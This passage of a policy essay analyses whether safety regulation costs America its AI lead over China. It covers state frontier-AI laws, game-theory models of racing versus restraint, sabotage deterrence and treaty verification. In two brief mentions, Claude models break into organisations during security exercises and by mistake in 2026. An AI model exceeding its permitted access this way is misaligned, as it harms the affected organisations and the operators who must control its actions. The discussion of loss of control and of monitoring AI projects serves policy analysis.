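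There is better evidence that European rules delay products. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025. Europeans waited most of a year for a product that Americans already had, but Meta could keep developing its models in the meantime, so the delay had little effect on America's position in the race.

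### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Its central provision, quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, would have made developers meet various safety requirements "before beginning to initially train" such a model. They would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. A new state board would have issued guidance and set audit standards.

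California's SB 1047 set off an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, according to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. The company said federal rules would do more to keep America's advantage over countries like China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

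The federal efforts that OpenAI praised included President Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked five months later. At Cruz's hearing, a senator asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether the federal standards agency should set standards for AI. Altman said "I don't think we need it" but added that it could be helpful, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. In 2025 the practical alternative to a state law was usually no law, although there are good reasons to prefer one national law to fifty state laws.

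Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention China in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same measure of computing power as SB 1047 but imposes far lighter duties. SB 1047's duties were therefore probably a bigger obstacle than its threshold.

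### Washington against the states

On May 22, 2025, two weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and Cruz, who had championed the ban, also voted to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed the removal, wanted Congress to pass protections for children and privacy before it overrode the states, so the vote was not a judgment on whether rules slow AI.

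In December Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had refused to do so through legislation. He told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. But a president cannot repeal a state's law, and by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

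That month a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The argument over a federal override was still going on in December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

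Meanwhile three states passed laws on frontier models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed final version | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time allowed to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
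| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

The laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical incidents. Unlike the EU's rules, the laws also deal with models that a company uses only internally. In California and New York, these developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from that use.

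Industry objections shaped the final laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what legislators gave up to reduce opposition, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. She complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

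Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped. OpenAI backed the bill while industry trade groups opposed it, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but it evidently did not regard every state law as a threat to American leadership.

### What compliance costs

Complying with these laws should be fairly cheap for a company that already publishes a safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that the major developers had made such frameworks standard practice. A developer may publish its risk summary when it releases a model, as part of the model card it would probably write anyway, without waiting for approval. To operate in New York, large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.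 But the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the state doesn't decide whether the model is safe enough.

If compliance takes 20 people and costs $10 million a year, it would use 2% of revenue at the smallest company with the full duties and 0.1% at one with revenue of $10 billion, so opponents of regulation are right that the burden falls more heavily on the smaller company. But a start-up below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts about its model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk, and one that trains smaller models has no duties. These laws therefore do little to protect OpenAI or Google from new competitors.

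The "patchwork" of state laws is also a smaller problem here than it sounds. The law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) criticizes the addition of another unique state standard and points to the different deadlines for reporting incidents. But a company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. This criticism would be much stronger if states started requiring different tests or incompatible safeguards.

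The laws cost companies little to comply with, partly because they require so little. In California and New York, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security exercises injured nobody, so a company would probably not have to report something similar. The same condition applies to stolen model weights. If a foreign government copied an American company's best model and nobody was hurt, these provisions would not require the company to tell either state, even though the theft could reduce America's lead.

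A company can also reduce its costs by promising less. It has to follow its published framework, but it may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Illinois's annual audit will check compliance, which will make promises harder to ignore but won't stop a company from withdrawing them.

### Which rules cost time

Paperwork costs hardly affect a national lead when companies are spending tens of billions on chips. Delays to developers could matter much more, and their length depends on when a rule takes effect.

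Suppose a developer trains a stronger model every six months, and a law requires a month of government testing before each release. If the developer may start on the next model while it waits, it loses a month of sales each time but still trains six models in three years. If the law forbids it to start the next model until testing is finished, each model takes seven months. After three years the developer has trained about five models and lost roughly five months of progress. By most estimates from mid-2026, that would use up most or all of the American lead over China.

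The first kind of delay does some harm, because developers use sales revenue to buy chips. But a developer can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so the frontier might not slow at all. That is good for the country's lead but less good for safety, because some people expect loss of control to begin in a developer's own laboratory.

SB 1047 came closest to making developers wait before training a model, but they could have written the required safety protocol while assembling data and chips, so the delay might have been short. The stronger objection was that a new board could later have extended the law to other models, which made its eventual burden hard to predict. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure and impose no waiting period before training or release. An audit like Illinois's takes staff time, but development can continue while the auditors work.

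Protecting a model's weights costs money and can slow researchers, who have to work behind more barriers. But a security rule that prevents one theft could save far more of a country's lead than the slowdown would lose. The state laws only require companies to describe their security. A binding security standard would be easier to justify to someone like Cruz than any other safety rule, because it would protect the lead directly.

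### China already checks models before release

In 2023 China went further than Biden's AI order by requiring an assessment before release, while the order required only test results. David Sacks wrote in January 2025 that the order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" He was right only in the sense that the Chinese assessment was mainly about political content.

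The Chinese system caused delays at first. Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, to the public, and Chinese media blamed the rules. But most of that wait came before the rules took effect in mid-August 2023. Officials approved ERNIE Bot and several competitors by the end of that month. By March 2025, companies had registered 346 services. Companies seem to have lost more time waiting for the government to decide on the rules than complying with them.

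Chinese developers also caught up while the system was in force. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These votes measure what users like and understate the gap on harder tasks, and Chinese models might have improved even faster without the checks. Still, America's main rival has had a check before release since 2023, so it is hard to argue that any such check ruins a country's chances.

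### Mutually assured deregulation

Most of these figures on China appear in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an August 2025 article by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. He argues that this belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than the safeguards would have. If those assumptions are wrong, two countries that drop their safeguards for fear of each other both become less secure.

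This account is well documented for the United States but weaker for China, as Abiri partly admits. China relaxed its strict draft rules on generative AI before issuing the final version in July 2023, dropping blanket licensing and softening a demand that AI output be accurate. But it kept the registration and security assessments, while the United States revoked its main requirement altogether.

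Abiri's evidence that good rules cost little comes mostly from other industries, and some of it is weak. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted clearer regulation, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He reports that companies completing a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably better companies to begin with. He also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

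His example from medicine is more useful. After Congress let the American drug regulator charge companies fees, the typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. A regulator with enough staff and fixed deadlines can evidently work much faster. But 9.9 months is longer than most estimates of America's lead over China, so if developers had to stop training during a similar review for AI, the country could lose its lead.

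Abiri is most persuasive about security. If rivals can copy or steal a new capability within months, a country that rushes ahead without safeguards faces the capability's dangers at home first, and soon from abroad as well. His argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to start improving itself very quickly, because a lead of a few months might then decide the outcome.

The speed of copying also limits what one country's rules can achieve. Suppose an American law prevents American models from helping anyone make a pathogen, and six months later a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that will. The law has delayed that help by six months, during which governments could improve screening of DNA orders or stockpile vaccines. For a longer delay, the United States would need China to adopt a similar rule.

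## Can rivals restrain themselves?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a burdensome safety rule if it expects the other to ignore it. Leopold Aschenbrenner and other supporters of a race think this rules out restraint, because a country that slows down lets its rival win. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can test this argument. Whether it holds depends mainly on how much the winner gains and how much danger each racer adds.

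### The same choice with different odds

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the usual defence of racing has this structure: if we don't build AGI, they will, and that would be worse. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

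A few percentage points of risk can turn one into the other. Imagine two countries that each score 0 if both hold back. A country that races alone gains V, and the other loses V. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so on average the gains and losses cancel out. Racing may also cause a catastrophe that costs each country D, with probability p1 if one country races and p2 if both do. The average scores are then:

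- racing alone: V − p1 × D
- holding back while the other races: −V − p1 × D
- both racing: −p2 × D

The table is an illustration with invented numbers, V = 10 and D = 100. It shows one country's score.

| p1 and p2 | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% and 20% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 | Trust dilemma |
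| 15% and 30% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −30 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −10 instead of −15 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get −10, though they would have got 0 if both had held back. In the trust dilemma, a country that races against a restrained rival gets −5, so neither wants to start. But if its rival is already racing, a country does better to join in (−20) than to stay out (−25). When the risk is highest, joining in gives −30, and a country should stay out even if its rival races.

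If its rival holds back, racing is worthwhile for a country only if p1, the risk of disaster when one country races, is below 10%, which is V divided by D. If the rival is already racing, joining is worthwhile as long as p2, the risk when both race, is less than 10 percentage points above p1. The country should then count only the danger that its own effort adds, because it faces the rest anyway. Someone can therefore be very afraid of AGI and still sensibly want to race.

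The size of the prize, V, matters as much as the risk. If V were 4 instead of 10, restraint would be the best choice in all three rows, whatever the rival did. Doubts about whether AGI would bring lasting dominance are therefore also a reason to think rivals could hold back.

A trust dilemma can still be hard to escape. With risks of 15% and 20%, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. With risks of 11% and 12%, it would need to be more than 90% confident that its rival will hold back.

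### Models of the race

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, would make restraint best in every case, but their text makes the intended payoffs clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

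The low figure depends on the large gap between 10 and 1, which Katzke and Futerman chose to illustrate their view that a race risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy. A president who thought all three unlikely would choose different numbers and might get a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also give both states the same payoffs, which leaves out what happens when one is ahead.

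*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon and published by RAND, presents a model that can produce either game. According to a summary by the finance scholar David Tan, restraint becomes stable in the model once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The invented game has a similar condition, p1 × D > V. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

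Tan's own model, first presented in December 2025, is much gloomier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two players who are both close to deploying AGI. Each month of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion but also gives the rival another month to go first. If the risk starts at 100% and falls by a tenth of its current level each month, for example, it takes about 15 months to reach 20%.

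If the winner takes everything, the two players' average payoffs are:

- going first: chance of safety × value of AGI − chance of catastrophe × D − cost of deployment
- coming second: −chance of catastrophe × D

A player goes first when the first payoff is higher. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it does not affect the choice.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, and D is again 100. A player will then deploy first if AGI is worth more than 1.25, because that is better than letting the rival do so. But the player expects a net gain only if AGI is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where rational players deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 51.25 but leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

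Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose a developer believes its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. It expects that going first would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, so it would deploy AGI even if it saw no other value in doing so. Two developers could easily each believe that they are the safer one, and Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is somewhat similar.

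Tan's result depends on the player having only two options, which are to deploy AGI now or to let its rival deploy an equally risky AGI now. In the invented game, this means that the rival always races and p1 equals p2. If the rival might also wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan makes this point about nuclear weapons, where nobody dies if neither side attacks, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

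The RAND model covers the period before a race begins, and Tan's the final stage. They are compatible, and together they suggest an agreement would be much easier to reach early. Tan also assumes that the winner gets nearly everything, which is doubtful if rivals can copy AGI or still have nuclear weapons. Sharing the prize would remove the suicide region, but in the example the loser would have to receive about 49% of it. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D, and Tan admits nobody could pay that much if D were a global catastrophe.

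*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The model measures the harm of that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

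Their formulas predict that evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and both benefit from a moratorium as long as each trusts the other to keep it. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

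When one state has a large lead, the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states do the same thing, and the cost of catastrophe is 2. The leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the laggard would race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. An agreement would probably have to offer the laggard something in return for pausing, such as access to the leader's technology.

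The 15% figure comes from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely, and the limits depend on it. The model's assumptions also favor a moratorium, since pausing removes all the risk and one state still eventually wins safely. Each side moves only once, so neither can observe the other and respond.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a moratorium. The revocation and the affiliations are reasons to examine their input numbers closely, though they don't affect the mathematics.

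None of these models can show which game the United States and China are playing, because that depends on risks nobody has measured. The models also treat each country as a single player, although the closest race in 2026 was among American companies. To keep an agreement with China, an American president would first have to make those companies comply.

### Restraint by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim. Because every state would expect sabotage, none would try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other. In January 2025, two months before he helped write the strategy, Alexandr Wang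 of Scale AI had told the new president in a newspaper advertisement that America had to win the AI war.

A state might first spy on a rival's AI project, then sabotage it covertly, then openly hack its data centres, and bomb them only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps known in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

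In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give several reasons to take the threat of sabotage seriously. Frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is weak, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think a voluntary halt would fail without some way to detect and stop violations, but that the threat of sabotage would push states towards inspections, because being inspected is better than being attacked.

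Sabotage must do more than destroy a project to deter a government from starting one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone earned 5. If sabotage stops four attempts out of five, a racer still averages 1, which is better than the 0 it gets from holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that halting a programme "would entail essentially the same costs" as having it sabotaged, so a determined government might as well try.

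If each failed attempt also costs the racer 2 in wasted chips and construction, the average drops to −0.6 and racing is no longer worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply along these lines, arguing that a racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and would face increasingly severe attacks. They add that the threat would be useful even if it only slowed the racer down or steered it towards safer methods. This is a good answer if most sabotage would work, but Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics of MAIM, think it probably wouldn't.

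#### Detection and thresholds

MAIM also requires a state to know when to act, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the strategy assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but mistakes do more harm under MAIM. A government that overestimates its rival in an ordinary race wastes money, whereas under MAIM it might attack a data centre that was only being used to train a better chatbot.

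*Superintelligence Strategy* sets its main threshold at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people, as distinct from research in which AI only helps. No company was known to have crossed that threshold by late 2026, but it was becoming hard to tell whether one had. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and a Chinese intelligence officer would have to judge from much less evidence.

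Rivals might also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, warned that recursion could run its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years more likely. They also argue that a threshold can deter without being precise. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But nobody outside a company can tell when its last human researcher stops choosing the experiments, whereas a power grid failure is obvious to everyone.

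#### Escalation and preventive attack

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies improve their security enough to stop hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes could still threaten a project. A dispute could then escalate directly to war. States might also attack early, while sabotage still worked.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. This is one reason Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would attack the other over AI. They do think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. They also warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a government overconfident in a crisis, because it might not know that its systems were already compromised.

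A little evidence points the other way. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the players who were behind regularly went to war. But the game's designers had told the players what was at stake. Real leaders would be less sure that a rival was about to win, and more afraid of a nuclear war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also for RAND, Mazarr considers the threat of sabotage not credible and prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) emphasize resilience most. They want to make America's AI industry hard to disrupt, much as hardened missile silos and submarines made a surprise nuclear attack less tempting during the Cold War.

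This contradicts MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a company that leaves its data centre open to Chinese sabotage probably also leaves its models open to Chinese theft. Resilience has fewer side effects. If a country can withstand a rival's new weapons and cyberattacks, the rival gains less by reaching AGI first, which is equivalent to lowering V. But resilience does nothing about a rival that loses control of its AI, so it would be a poor substitute for an agreement.

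### What an agreement would have to check

A treaty and a threat of sabotage depend on much the same information. Each country has to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, and what they are used for. Counting and locating the chips is far easier than finding out how they are used.

Counting new chips would be fairly simple, because a handful of companies make most of them. Manufacturers could register each chip and its buyer, and inspectors could check periodically whether the buyer still had it. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The location features that the White House proposed for catching smugglers could also support a treaty.

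Older chips are a bigger problem. Companies have already sold millions without such a register, smugglers have moved some, and Huawei makes its own. If a country owned 3 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the missing 150,000 would still be enough to build a very large cluster.

Such a cluster would be hard to hide from satellites. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 150,000 chips need around 225 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. Governments can look for new power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat without anyone's permission. Katzke and Futerman also propose outside auditors, whistleblower protections and monitoring built into the chips, so that a cheater would have to get past several checks at once.

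Satellites cannot show what a data centre is doing. The same building might be training a stronger model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of AI researchers. Training needs large groups of chips that exchange data constantly, so a treaty could limit how many chips a company may connect. But copies of an AI researcher could run on smaller groups of chips, as copies of a chatbot do, and their research is the activity most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

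Inspectors could learn more from inside. A developer might keep a sealed record of its training, including copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors would choose an hour of training at random, repeat it, and check that the result matches the record. They would need the developer's data and methods, which are the secrets its rivals most want. One solution is to repeat the training on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match. The two governments would then have to agree on a machine that neither suspected of spying for the other.

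Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to build trust often reveal too much for security. Other research suggests that treaties work best when a technology's military and civilian versions look different and the technology is not yet part of ordinary life. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That was more believable in 2024, when they could imagine a separate government project. By late 2026, the companies closest to automating AI research were using chips and models much like the ones they sold to the public.

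They expect a forbidden project to become smaller and easier to hide if developers can spread training over many sites, or if better methods greatly reduce the number of chips they need. Agreements based on chip counts may therefore become less reliable over time.

The United States and China could verify a limit on the size of data centres, or a promise to announce new ones, mostly with methods they already have, but verifying a ban on automated AI research would require much more access than either has offered. An early agreement on data centres would still be useful because it would slow the largest training runs and give inspectors some practice.

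Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. But once AGI is close, a country that sees its rival about to build it might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. The best inspections would therefore show whether a country was keeping its promise while revealing as little as possible about its progress.

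### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment the White House published in its account of the meeting. The commitment covers one decision, which both governments had strong reasons to keep under human control.

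Little more became public until September 2026. After a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The table separates official texts and announcements from officials' remarks.

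| 2026 | Subject | On what record |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue between the two governments on AI | The US government announced it |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | The US government announced it |
| November | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's official account of the talks |
| November | The need for some "joint guardrails" | Trump said the leaders agreed on this, without giving details |
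| November | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed on this; no written statement released after the talks included it |

Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports Trump's remark and the Chinese account. Bessent's claim comes from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), which also notes that the written statements did not include it. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

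The incident channel is probably the most useful of these. If one of the organisations that Claude models broke into by mistake in 2026 had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American attack. With a channel, Washington could quickly explain what had happened and help stop the break-in. China might not believe the explanation, but it would be more likely to if officials on both sides had already used the channel for smaller incidents. A channel also doesn't slow either country down, which helps explain why they could agree on one.

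"Joint guardrails" could mean anything from shared tests for dangerous models to a limit on training. Xi had used the phrase "always under human control" in Shanghai in July, and Chinese officials define human control broadly, so its use in the Chinese account doesn't show that Beijing accepted a new obligation. Neither phrase commits a government to stop or delay any model.

Katzke and Futerman regard public promises as a weak way to bind a state, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake will accept the embarrassment of breaking one. In a trust dilemma, though, even weak promises can help. They can make each side think the other is more likely to hold back, even though they don't change what either side gains by racing. A promise that appears only in the recipient's version of a conversation does this badly, because the side that made it can later deny it.

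The agreement that Bessent described would be hard to apply even if both sides wrote it down. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by AI is involved in the decision but may do little more than press a button. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and that a state that feared it was falling behind might find such a system attractive again. Satellites could not show whether a person or a program was giving the orders in a Chinese or American command post, and neither country would readily let the other's inspectors in.
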